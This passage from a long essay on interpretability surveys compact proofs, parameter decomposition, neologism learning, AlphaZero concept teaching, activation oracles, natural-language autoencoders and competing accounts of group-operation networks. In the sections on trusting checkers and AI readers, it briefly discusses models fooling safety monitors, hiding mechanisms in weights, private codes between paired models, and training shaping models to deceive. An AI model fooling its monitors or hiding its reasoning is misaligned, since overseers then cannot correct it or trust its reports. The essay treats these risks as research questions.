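The prediction therefore did badly in deep, narrow networks. The second phase, which closed on 17 October 2026, was a more favourable test. Its networks had 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. Wu and colleagues conjecture that their method's error depends on depth divided by width. This ratio was eight times smaller in the second phase than in the first.

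### Searching for the shortest description

Gross and colleagues found a mechanism by hand and then measured how much work it saved. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) instead have a program search directly for a short description, using a method called *attribution-based parameter decomposition*. They point out that a neuron-by-neuron account of a network is perfectly accurate but needlessly long. Their method looks for components that add up to the network's original weights. Each component is a full set of weights for the whole network, so it can spread over many neurons and several layers.

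Suppose a language model stores the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered across its layers. Those weights should form one component. Deleting it should change the output when the model needs that fact, and not otherwise. The description for each input should be as short as possible and cover only the components in use.

Training adjusts the components to reduce three penalties:

- The first penalty is for any difference between the sum of the components and the network's weights. This is stricter than matching outputs.
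- The second is for needing many components at once. For each input, the program estimates how much each component contributes to the output and keeps only the top few. It then trains those few to reproduce the network's output by themselves.
- The third is for complicated components. A grid of 100 × 100 weights normally takes 10,000 numbers to write down. If every row is a multiple of the same row, 200 numbers are enough, 100 for the row and 100 for the multiples. The penalty favours grids with few such patterns and components that use few layers.

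The second penalty alone would allow components that get the right output by the wrong steps, so in some experiments the researchers also trained the components to reproduce some of the network's intermediate activations.

Braun and colleagues tested the method on three small networks whose mechanisms they already knew. The first compresses many features into fewer dimensions and then reconstructs them, and the method found a separate component for each feature. The second computes more functions than it has neurons, and the third does the same with the functions spread over several layers. In both, the method found a component for each function. The components matched the known mechanisms with only small errors in all three networks.

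None of the penalties depends on a reader, so these results support the idea that a search for short descriptions can find real mechanisms without anyone judging what is intuitive. But the researchers designed or chose the networks to have separate mechanisms that are rarely active together, which is what the method looks for. They also report that the method takes a lot of computation and is sensitive to its settings. Nobody can check its answers in the same way for a network whose mechanism is unknown.

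### The compressed file

If an explanation only had to be short and exact, the best explanation of a network might be a zip file of its weights, which would not help a person understand how the network works.

Supporters can reply that a zip file fails their test too. One would have to unpack the file and run the network as before to establish anything about the network. The file takes up less storage, but the proof for the largest-number network would still take 140 trillion operations. A useful description must be short in a form that people or programs can reason with.

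An explanation should also separate structure from noise. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal overview by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, explains this distinction with two measures. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of digits is the length of the shortest program that prints it, which depends somewhat on the programming language. A random string has nearly the highest complexity possible, although "it's random" covers everything important about it. *Sophistication* counts only the part of the description that specifies the kind of string, and leaves out the digits needed to identify the particular one. A zip file of a network's weights has to preserve every accidental detail. The overview suggests that explanations of networks should build on ideas like sophistication, but says that the centre does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example.

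An explanation could save a huge amount of work and still mean nothing to anyone, so part of the objection stands. The centre accepts this, and says its approach is ambitious and mechanistic but perhaps not "interpretability". It plans to train AI systems to reduce the estimated probability of catastrophe, which requires only the estimate. But a doctor using the pneumonia model needs more than an accurate estimate of how often it will be wrong, because she can't work out from that which patients are in danger.

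### Trusting the checker

If nobody can read a proof, people have to trust whatever checks it. Compact proofs require fairly little trust, because the checker repeats simple arithmetic and a mathematician who reads the general argument once can apply it to all 151 networks. People also have to understand what the proof establishes. This is easy when the claim is about a network's accuracy at finding the largest of four numbers, but it would be much harder for a claim that a language model will never do anything catastrophic. The Alignment Research Center's scheme relies on another AI system to recognise catastrophes, and the centre concedes that a more capable model might fool that system.

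Heuristic explanations require more trust than proofs do, because the estimation algorithm doesn't have to verify them. The centre gives the example of a training procedure that tries many random networks and keeps an unusual one whose average output is far from what its structure would suggest. A program that monitored the training could detect this, but could not give a short proof of it from the finished weights. The centre would let the explanation assert it without proof, so people would have to trust the program that monitored the training and wrote the explanation. The centre hopes to guarantee that its estimates are accurate on average over many training runs, which is weaker than a guarantee about the one network that a company wants to release.

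The possibility of hidden mechanisms is also a reason to watch training instead of studying only the finished network. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn anything from its code except what it outputs for each input. The overview warns that someone could hide a mechanism in a network's weights in the same way. A reader with unlimited vocabulary but only the finished weights would then understand the mechanism no better than someone who could only run the network.

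### How far exactness can reach

Exact explanations may be out of reach for large models, since they are already hard to find for tiny ones. In 2026 the Alignment Research Center published *AlgZoo*, a collection of small trained networks intended as test cases. The largest one that the centre's researchers think they more or less fully understand has 32 weights. They have put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 weights, without success. Llama 3.1 8B has about 18 million times as many weights as that network.

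The smallest network that the researchers describe in detail has ten weights and outputs which of two numbers is the second largest. They showed that it divides the possible inputs into six regions and applies a simple formula in each. It can go wrong only where two coefficients in a formula should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,048. From this they calculated an error rate of about one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate this precisely by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

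They also tested whether the explanation was complete, using a method they call *surprise accounting*. They count how many bits of luck it would take for all the facts in the explanation to hold by chance. A weight that has to be positive, for example, adds one bit. An explanation is complete if the total is no more than the amount of selection that training applied to the weights. The total here was about 40 bits, and they think this explanation plausibly qualifies. Checking every region would not work for larger networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps.

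The network with 432 weights and 16 neurons finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers. The researchers worked out what five of the neurons do. Some keep track of the largest number so far, and others of the largest with one number left out. These quantities help because the second-largest number becomes the maximum when the largest is left out. The researchers used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand. It is right 99% of the time, compared with 95.3% for the trained one.

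The explanation is incomplete by the standard of exactness, although many people would say that the researchers had understood the trick. They could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in their own design, and their small approximation errors mattered more as they moved on to more complex neurons, so they could not calculate why the network is right 95.3% of the time instead of, say, 90% or 99%.

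Instead of exactness, supporters can aim to beat sampling, which the centre considers an easier goal. But it says that even matching sampling on this network would be a major breakthrough. Language models pose a further difficulty because nobody has a formula for the texts people send them. The overview says that researchers will have to learn about those texts from samples. It argues that this is safer than sampling the model's behaviour, because training may have shaped the model to deceive people and nothing has shaped the texts that way. On the programme's prospects, it says that good explanations of structure in simple models would be a huge win and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag".

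## The view that readers should learn new concepts

Alex was stuck on the Jane Street puzzle until he thought of hash functions, and the researchers who cannot explain a network with 432 weights may be missing a concept too. If legibility depends on which concepts a reader knows, people can make more mechanisms legible by learning new ones. On this view, an explanation may use ideas that nobody finds intuitive yet, as long as someone can learn them.

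A network may use concepts that no textbook contains, unlike the Fourier analysis that Nanda needed. When the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, its 37th move in the second game surprised the best human players. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, suggest that AlphaGo had learned a general pattern that people had not thought of. Nobody had identified the pattern when they wrote the paper.

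### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim want researchers to give machine concepts new names, even where an old name seems to fit. OpenAI researchers found a neuron whose activation roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, which became known as the sentiment neuron. The familiar word can lead people to assume that the neuron responds to exactly what they mean by sentiment. A label such as "sentiment-M", with M for machine, reminds them that the machine's concept probably differs from theirs in ways they have yet to discover.

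A new word also needs a useful level of detail. A word for one exact arrangement of chairs round a table would rarely come up, while "thing" applies to everything and conveys almost nothing. Similarly, a complete account of a network's weights is too detailed to reuse, and a test of its outputs alone is too coarse.

People could also describe a new concept in existing words, however many it takes. The three researchers accept that this may always be possible, but they compare it to having to describe a house every time it comes up. Without the short word, nobody could form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but it doesn't support the title of their paper, because a cumbersome description can still be understandable. New names also have a drawback, as the experiments with alien meals and medicines showed.

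To teach a language model a new word, researchers add a token to its vocabulary and give it an *embedding*, the list of numbers a model stores for each token. They then write prompts that contain the word, such as "Give me a ___ answer", and pair each prompt with a preferred response and a rejected one. Training changes only the new embedding, adjusting it until the model favours the preferred responses, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent.

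With one such word in the prompt, Google's Gemma model gave much more varied answers when asked to guess a whole number from 1 to 9. Without the word, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses would find a hidden number only about 20% of the time. Ten random guesses would find it 69% of the time.

The researchers trained another word to teach people one of the model's concepts. Gemma answered each question several times and scored its own answers, and the researchers trained the word on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When asked for "extremely good" answers, in this new sense of "good", Gemma scored its answers 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when asked for "extremely not good" ones. Asked for an extremely not good tiramisu recipe, it refused and warned about hazardous ingredients. A person who reads enough of these answers can learn something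 about Gemma's standards, for example that it rates refusals poorly.

A new word trained into a model is defined only by its embedding, which people can't read. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) therefore asked the model what its new words meant. They trained seven words on a small Gemma model, for concepts such as flattery, wrong answers and single-sentence answers. The model's description of a word might have been invented, so they replaced the word in the prompt with the description and measured whether the model still behaved the same way. On average, the words themselves moved the model 92% of the way from its usual behaviour to the behaviour in the training examples. Long descriptions, which a stronger model compiled from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, moved it 83%, and the best single synonym moved it 39%.

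Some of the synonyms worked for no reason a person could see. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that produces single-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length of its answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a *machine-only synonym* for brevity. A description can therefore pass a test in which the reader is a model and still be meaningless or misleading to people.

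Most of the seven concepts were already human ones. A better candidate for a machine concept is a word that the researchers trained to mean "more probable according to a stronger Gemini model". Gemma gave such answers 67% of the time with this word, compared with 28% when it saw five examples in the prompt instead. The researchers did not test whether people could learn this concept. All these words name kinds of behaviour, so someone who mastered them would still not know the steps by which the model produces that behaviour.

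### Teaching grandmasters

Chess offers a direct test of whether people can learn a machine's concepts. DeepMind's AlphaZero became much stronger than any person by playing only against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that the program's activations still reflect many human chess concepts. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people did not already have, then tried to teach them to grandmasters.

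AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. For a given position, the researchers compared the line of play that the search preferred with lines that it rated clearly lower. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in a layer's activations, meaning a list of weights, one for each neuron. They then looked for a list, mostly zeros, that gives a higher weighted sum of activations at each step of the preferred line than at the same step of the others. Suppose three neurons have activations 2, 5 and 1 in the preferred line and 2, 3 and 4 in a lower-rated one. The list 0, 1, 0 qualifies because it gives sums of 5 and 3. Comparing several steps and several lower-rated lines rules out most lists that fit by accident. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the comparison.

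This produced many candidate concepts, some of them useless or already familiar. To find out which were teachable, the researchers used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student. They chose one that agreed with the finished program on the best move in fewer than 20% of the positions that exemplify a concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. As a control, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved much less. Testing for teachability eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

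To test for novelty, the researchers collected the network's activations on grandmasters' games and on AlphaZero's own games, and extracted the main directions from each set. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions reproduced it more closely than the human ones did, which removed another 27.1% of the concepts. Passing this test shows that a concept is more typical of AlphaZero's play than of human play, but it doesn't show that the concept is new to grandmasters, who might know an idea and rarely use it.

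Four grandmasters who had each won a world championship title first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

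| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved, but the sample is tiny, and Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The researchers report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because a mix of gains and losses like this implies an error of at least 0.3. The improvement may well be real, but it is less certain than reported.

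The grandmasters also had no control like the one for the student networks. Without a group that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, nobody can tell whether the grandmasters learned these concepts or AlphaZero's general style. They may also have only learned to look harder for strange moves. The researchers mention this possibility but think players this strong are less susceptible to it because they search for such moves anyway.

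In a puzzle illustrating one of the concepts, the grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first put it on a different square, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then moved it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn advance weakened Black's king so much that White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, normally a bad trade. The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles on this concept before studying it and two of four afterwards.

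Schut and colleagues try to describe the concept, but admit that it is not clear exactly what its examples have in common. The grandmaster may therefore have learned to use a concept that nobody can state. That could count as progress by de Regt's standard, which treats understanding as a skill. But this skill is finding AlphaZero's moves, and it does not include knowing how AlphaZero's network computes them.

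### Concepts that nobody could learn

Some machine concepts may be impossible for any human to learn. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the set of concepts that a machine can use, C_M, from the set that a person understands, C_H. If C_H contains all of C_M, the person can understand all the machine's concepts immediately. Otherwise, the person may be able to learn some of the missing concepts with effort, a good explanation or a translation into familiar terms. For example, a ten-year-old looking at the modular addition network could learn what "frequency" means. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term *alien concepts* for those that nobody could translate into human terms. Nobody can give a clear example of one, since successfully explaining it would prove that it wasn't alien.

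Alien concepts would obstruct interpretability only if a model's behaviour depended on them. The principle of explanatory optimism applies to intelligences "within some explanatory complexity class", a term that Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define. Under its strong form, people can understand everything important for the behaviour of such an intelligence, which rules out any dependence on alien concepts. Under its weak form, which is all that interpretability requires, they can understand most of it.

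They offer the principle as a conjecture and say they give no arguments for it, but they suggest an analogy with computers. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory, and perhaps any sufficiently capable mind can likewise understand any other of the same class. People would have ample time, notes and other tools.

The analogy might make the principle too easy to satisfy. With enough paper and time, a person can carry out every step of any neural network without understanding it. If understanding requires more than that, the analogy no longer supports the principle. Readers also don't have unlimited time. Someone who read eight hours a day for fifty years would get through about two billion words, roughly a quarter of the number of weights in Llama 3.1 8B.

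A failed lesson is weak evidence against the principle. Five of the 13 chess concepts produced no improvement, but the grandmasters had limited time to study and only one method of teaching. Stronger evidence would be a concept that able people fail to learn after years of varied teaching, even though other networks readily learn it from examples. The original network would also have to clearly depend on the concept, so that deleting it changes the network's behaviour. One such concept would count against the strong form of the principle. To cast doubt on the weak form, researchers would need many, together accounting for most of what the network does. Even then, a supporter could hope for a better explanation, so a conclusive refutation would probably require a mathematical proof.

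### AI systems as readers

The reader can also be an AI system that already knows Fourier analysis, group theory and much else. It could examine a mechanism and explain it in plain language, so people would have little to learn. Several methods of this kind appeared in 2025 and 2026, and they differ mainly in how researchers check the explanations.

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons in the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write a short description of each. A second model, using only the description, then predicted whether the neuron would respond to a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random texts. This is a lenient test, because even a vague description such as "place names" would rule out most random texts.

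A harder test is to simulate a neuron from its description. The researchers removed a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, then put back activations that another model had guessed from the description, token by token. Where the neuron responds strongly, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The descriptions also guided the writing of texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

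Other systems read whole layers of activations. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes oracles trained on about a million examples for four models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each oracle can also read activations from fine-tuned versions of its model.

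The simplest way to check an oracle is to ask about something the researchers already know from the text the model was processing. But *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle might pass by reconstructing the text from the activations and answering from that, which would reveal nothing about what the model had worked out for itself. According to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), the answers don't indicate how certain they are, and an earlier test on safety tasks found about half of them too generic to check. An oracle's failure to mention a concept is also hard to interpret. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between the concept's presence in the activations and the oracle's ability to put it into words.

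Another check doesn't require known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained pairs of models. One model describes an activation in English, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the first model for descriptions that help the second do this accurately. For three Claude models, the rebuilt activations captured 60% to 80% of the variation among the originals.

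Two models trained together could develop a private code in which ordinary words like "lack" take on a different meaning. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Accuracy fell only slightly, so the second model was mostly relying on the ordinary meaning of the words.

The descriptions have already led researchers to a discovery they could confirm. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Long before it did so, the idea that the user's first language was really Russian appeared repeatedly in the descriptions of its activations. The researchers suspected faulty training data, and found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not.

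But many individual claims in the descriptions are false. The descriptions contain made-up quotations and name sources that do not appear in the text, and these errors did not become less common during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise people to read for themes and to trust claims more when they recur across several tokens.

The pairs may reveal more than the surrounding text does. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on questions such as which of nine languages was the native language of an English essay's writer. With nearly all of the 32 ways of asking, the model did better when it read descriptions of a few of its own activations than when it read the essay itself. Descriptions that only reconstructed the text would not explain that advantage.

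*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) objects that a description can be good enough to rebuild an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. When Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it first represents Texas and then answers "Austin". "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first describes how the model got there. If both led to the same rebuilt activation, they would score the same, and so would a false account that happened to point to Texas. In an earlier study, researchers tested the role of the Texas representation directly by replacing it with one of California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

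Researchers can also use the pairs of models to intervene on activations. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit words in the description of its activation to mouse words, rebuilt an activation from each version and added the difference to the model's own activation. About half the time, the line no longer ended in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Šekrst and Geld accept that such edits show that a state influences the output, but deny that they settle whether the description characterises the state correctly, for example as a belief that the model is being tested. They add that researchers usually have no independent record of hidden goals to compare the description with.

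These descriptions, which are in ordinary English, also bear on whether people need new words. They leave 20% to 40% of the variation in the activations unexplained. Some of that variation may be content that English has no words for, but short descriptions and imperfect training could also account for some of it. Researchers could let the two models add a few trained words of the kind that Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose, and compare the result with allowing longer descriptions. If the new words helped much more, a lack of English words would probably be part of the problem, and someone would then have to teach people the new ones.

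### Trusting a report

Suppose an AI system examines the network that adds modulo 113 and reports that the network turns the hands of several clocks, each at its own speed. A person who can't check the weights believes the report because the system's earlier reports were correct. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this kind of belief to trusting an oracle, since it rests on the source's record and not on the content of the explanation. They want interpretability to give people reasons based on that content.

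A person who takes the clocks on trust still understands part of the mechanism if they can use them to work out which answers a single hand would barely tell apart. If the system had reported only that the network's method was sound, they could have believed it just as firmly without being able to predict anything new. One can test their understanding by asking questions that the report does not answer, while the AI system is unavailable. Someone who has to consult the system every time does not understand the mechanism, though having access to an expert may be enough for a decision.

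The report also has to be true, but people can sometimes check this without following the mechanism. They can see whether an intervention, such as swapping Texas for California, has the effect the report predicts.

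## When two expert descriptions fit the same network

A reader who relies on an expert's report can ask a second expert to examine the same network, but the two may disagree even if both have read the weights carefully. This has happened with small networks that combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging a set of objects. One team concluded that the networks multiply matrices. Another team repeated the work and concluded that the networks sort permutations into blocks. Each account is clear to a reader who knows the relevant mathematics. Either the two accounts describe the same mechanism in different terms, or at least one is wrong.

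### Groups, matrices and blocks

Both accounts come from group theory. A *group* is a collection of things with a rule for combining any two of them into another member of the collection. One member, the *identity*, leaves every member it is combined with unchanged, and every member has an *inverse* that combines with it to give the identity. Combining three members in a row must also give the same result whichever neighbouring pair is combined first. The numbers from 0 to 112 form a group under addition modulo 113, with 0 as the identity and 108 as the inverse of 5.

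The shuffles of a row of cards form a group too. If three cards start in the order ABC, swapping the first two gives BAC, and then swapping the last two gives BCA. Doing the swaps in the opposite order gives ACB and then CAB, so the order matters, unlike in addition. Three cards have six possible shuffles and five cards have 120.

A *representation* assigns a matrix, a square grid of numbers, to each member of a group, in such a way that multiplying two members' matrices gives the matrix of their combination. For shuffles, one can use a grid with a column for each starting position and a row for each finishing position, and put a 1 wherever a card makes that move. Swapping the first two of three cards gives:

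| | From 1 | From 2 | From 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **To 1** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **To 2** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **To 3** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Mathematicians split representations into the smallest possible pieces, called *irreducible* representations. For five cards, the 5 × 5 shuffle matrices split into a 4 × 4 piece, the *standard representation*, and a 1 × 1 piece that assigns 1 to every shuffle. The *sign representation* assigns 1 to a shuffle that takes an even number of swaps and −1 to one that takes an odd number.

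The *character* of a member is the sum of the entries on its matrix's diagonal, from top left to bottom right. For a shuffle matrix, this is the number of cards that stay in place, which is 1 for the swap above and 3 for the identity. In the standard representation, the character is one less. No member has a higher character than the identity.

A *subgroup* is a smaller group inside a group, and it divides the whole group into blocks of equal size called *cosets*. Under addition modulo 6, the numbers 0 and 3 form a subgroup, because 3 + 3 = 0. Adding 1 to both gives the block 1 and 4, and adding 2 gives 2 and 5. With five cards, A to E, the 24 shuffles that leave E in position 5 form a subgroup. One of its cosets contains the 24 shuffles that move E to position 1, another contains the 24 that move E to position 2, and so on.

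### An account in matrices

In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda studied a network with one layer of 128 neurons that takes two shuffles of five objects and scores each of the 120 possible shuffles as the result of combining them. The project began with a conversation in which Joe Benton and Sam Marks saw a connection between the task and representation theory, and Marks contributed the core idea of the algorithm.

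On this account, the network looks up a matrix for each of the two shuffles and multiplies the two matrices. For each candidate c, it then multiplies that product by the matrix of c's inverse and takes the character of the result as c's score. If c is the right answer, its inverse undoes the combined shuffle and leaves the identity, which has the highest character. With shuffle matrices, the score is the number of cards that c puts in the right place. If the right answer is BCA, then BCA scores 3, ACB scores 1 because only C is in the right place, and CAB scores 0.

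Modular addition is a special case. Each frequency corresponds to a representation made of 2 × 2 rotation matrices, and the character is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the score that Nanda and colleagues found.

The evidence came from the network's scores, weights and neurons. The characters of two representations, the standard and the sign, accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the scores. The input weights for the two shuffles used only 17 of 120 possible independent directions, which are the 16 entries of the standard matrices and the single entry of the sign. Chughtai and colleagues could also recover the standard matrix of the combined shuffle almost exactly from the neurons' activations. Deleting that matrix from the activations raised the network's error from about 0.000002 to 7.55, well above the 4.8 from giving all 120 candidates equal probability. Deleting the matrices of the two separate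 shuffles made no difference.

This is strong evidence that the activations contain the product. It doesn't show how the neurons compute the product when each one only adds up its inputs and replaces negative sums with zero. Chughtai and colleagues left that step largely unexplained.

### An account in cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same design and trained 128 networks on shuffles of five objects and 100 on shuffles of six. They noticed that the input to one neuron took only a few distinct values, each belonging to one coset of a subgroup with 20 members. The shuffles of five objects have only 156 subgroups, so a program could test them all on every neuron. For more than 99.2% of the neurons, the cosets of some subgroup helped explain the values, and in most cases the fit was nearly perfect.

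Suppose a neuron helps determine whether two shuffles together move card E from position 5 to position 1. The first shuffle moves E to position k, and the second moves the card in position m to position 1, so E ends up in position 1 only if k and m are equal. In an example from Stander and colleagues, the second shuffle contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 to the neuron as m goes from 1 to 5, and the first contributes the same numbers with the opposite sign as k goes from 1 to 5. When k and m are both 2, the contributions are −2 and 2, which cancel. When k is 4 and m is 2, they add up to 4, so the neuron is active and E cannot be in position 1. The output weights then lower the scores of the 24 candidates that put it there.

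But when k is 2 and m is 4, the sum is −4. The neuron turns this into 0, the same output it gives when the positions match, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to detect these cases. There are 25 combinations of a starting and a finishing position, and ruling out the wrong ones identifies the combined shuffle.

Stander and colleagues tested this account by altering the networks. Reversing the sign of one shuffle's contributions should stop them from cancelling, and it reduced accuracy to 0%. Reversing the signs for both shuffles left accuracy at 100%. They also replaced the neurons' function with the absolute value, which turns −4 into 4 instead of 0, so that one neuron can do the work of two. This reduced the average error by a factor of about five million without further training, a result that the matrix account gives no reason to expect.

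### What the two teams disagreed about

Stander and colleagues wrote that their conclusions were completely different from those of Chughtai and colleagues. They found no evidence that the weights store matrices or that the neurons multiply them, apart from the 1 and −1 of the sign representation. They also explained why the scores resemble characters. Two shuffles share a coset for each card they move to the same place, so counting shared cosets gives the same number as counting cards in the right place, which is the character.

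Some of their evidence counted more directly against the matrix account. Neurons that responded to the same coset had similar output weights, with an average correlation of 81.4%. For neurons that responded to different but closely related subgroups, such as those that leave card A or card B in place, the correlation was about zero, even though these neurons often used the same representation. The matrix account therefore groups together neurons whose output weights are uncorrelated.

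Neither team had shown that the other's observations were wrong. A neuron can take its values from the entries of one representation and also be constant on cosets.

### Combining the accounts

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found that both earlier teams had described individual neurons correctly but missed how the neurons work together. Wu and colleagues' account starts from sets of points that the matrices of a representation rearrange among themselves. For three cards, the points are the corners of an equilateral triangle, and each shuffle corresponds to a rotation or reflection that moves every corner to a corner. For five cards, they are five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. Wu and colleagues call such a set a *ρ-set*, after the usual symbol for a representation.

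From each shuffle, a neuron receives only a particular point's position along one fixed direction after the shuffle, not a whole matrix. The three corners of a triangle can lie at 1, 0 and −1 along such a direction, and these numbers play the same part as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 in the five-card example. The new finding was that the neurons for a representation all use the same direction, and that there is one neuron for every pair of points, with equal weight.

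The case of three cards is small enough to work out in full. There are nine neurons, one for each combination of a starting and a finishing position. If neither shuffle moves any card, their outputs are:

| | From 1 | From 2 | From 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **To 1** | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **To 2** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **To 3** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To score a candidate, the network adds up the outputs for the candidate's three moves and subtracts the total. The right answer here is ABC, which leaves every card in place and picks out the three zeros on the diagonal. BAC moves A from 1 to 2 and B from 2 to 1, so it picks out 0, 1 and 0.

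| Candidate | Cards in the right place | Amount subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| **ABC** | **3** | **0** |
| BAC | 1 | 1 |
| ACB | 1 | 1 |
| CBA | 1 | 2 |
| BCA | 0 | 2 |
| CAB | 0 | 2 |

Other pairs of shuffles only rearrange the grid of outputs. The second shuffle reorders the rows, and the first reorders the columns. If the first shuffle swaps the first two cards and the second swaps the last two, the rows become (1, 0, 2), (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The right answer, BCA, moves A from position 1 to 3, B from 2 to 1 and C from 3 to 2, and the three entries for these moves are again zeros. The wrong answers get the same five totals as before, in a different order.

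The grid also shows how far the two earlier accounts agree. Each entry is a comparison of cosets, as Stander and colleagues said. But rearranging a grid's rows and columns is the same as multiplying it by shuffle matrices, so the nine outputs together are the second shuffle's matrix times a fixed grid times the first shuffle's matrix. Chughtai and colleagues were almost right about the layer as a whole, but they left out the fixed grid. That grid makes the scores differ slightly from characters. In the table, BAC and CBA each have one card in the right place, but the network subtracts more from CBA. Such differences may partly explain why characters accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the scores rather than all of it.

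Wu and colleagues proved that, for the weights connecting one shuffle to one neuron, their description holds exactly when both earlier observations do. Neither observation is enough by itself. For example, the character uses the entries of only one representation, but if only the identity has the highest value, the character isn't constant on the cosets of any subgroup.

The combined account also solved a puzzle that Chughtai and colleagues had reported. Multiplying the standard representation by the sign gives another 4 × 4 representation. This one performs better for the same total size of weights, yet networks learned it much less often. Wu and colleagues point out that the smallest ρ-set has five points for the standard representation but ten for the other, so covering every pair of points takes at least 25 neurons for the standard and 100 for the other. Across all the representations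 of this group, networks more often learn the ones that need fewer points.

### Testing the accounts with proofs

Wu, Jason Gross and colleagues then used compact proofs, which Gross had helped to develop. A program builds an idealised version of a network that follows their description exactly. This version produces the same scores for every pair of shuffles, but in a different order, so running it once shows how far the right answer's score is ahead for all 14,400 pairs. The program then calculates how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones, and counts a pair as correct only if the right answer's lead is larger than that difference.

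They trained 100 networks on five objects. Checking every pair took an average of 2.20 seconds per network, and the proof took 0.75 seconds. The proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks. It would save more time on larger groups, because the time needed to check every pair grows with the cube of the group's size, while the time needed for the proof grows with the square.

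The earlier accounts did much worse. A proof based on cosets guaranteed 0% for every network. It could establish that the right answer led in the idealised version, but the possible difference from the real network was always larger than the lead. The coset account doesn't specify exactly which values a neuron should have, so the program had to assume the worst case. Wu and colleagues also could not get a useful guarantee from the matrix account alone with less work than checking every pair.

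A failed proof is only weak evidence against a description, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, because someone has to turn the description into a program, and a cleverer program might have needed fewer pessimistic assumptions. But a successful proof is strong evidence for a description, and it was a stricter test than the earlier experiments. When Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network that could not work as the coset account says, the results went in the same direction as before, so the account could pass those tests even if it was wrong.

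For about half of the networks, the new proof also guaranteed little or nothing. In many of these, the neurons used different directions, or some pairs of points had no neuron. The networks whose neurons used different directions also had larger errors and weights, so training had probably settled on a worse solution. All 100 networks still fitted both earlier descriptions. An expert in representations and an expert in cosets could therefore have found what they each expected in the neurons of one of these networks, and agreed with each other, without knowing how the whole network gets its answers.

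### Clocks and pizzas

Modular addition led to the opposite dispute: one team distinguished two algorithms, and others tried to describe them as one. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained two kinds of small transformer to add modulo 59. One kind had ordinary attention, where the input determines how much information the model takes from each position, and the other had constant attention, which always takes the same amount from both numbers. The team concluded that the two kinds of transformer used different algorithms.

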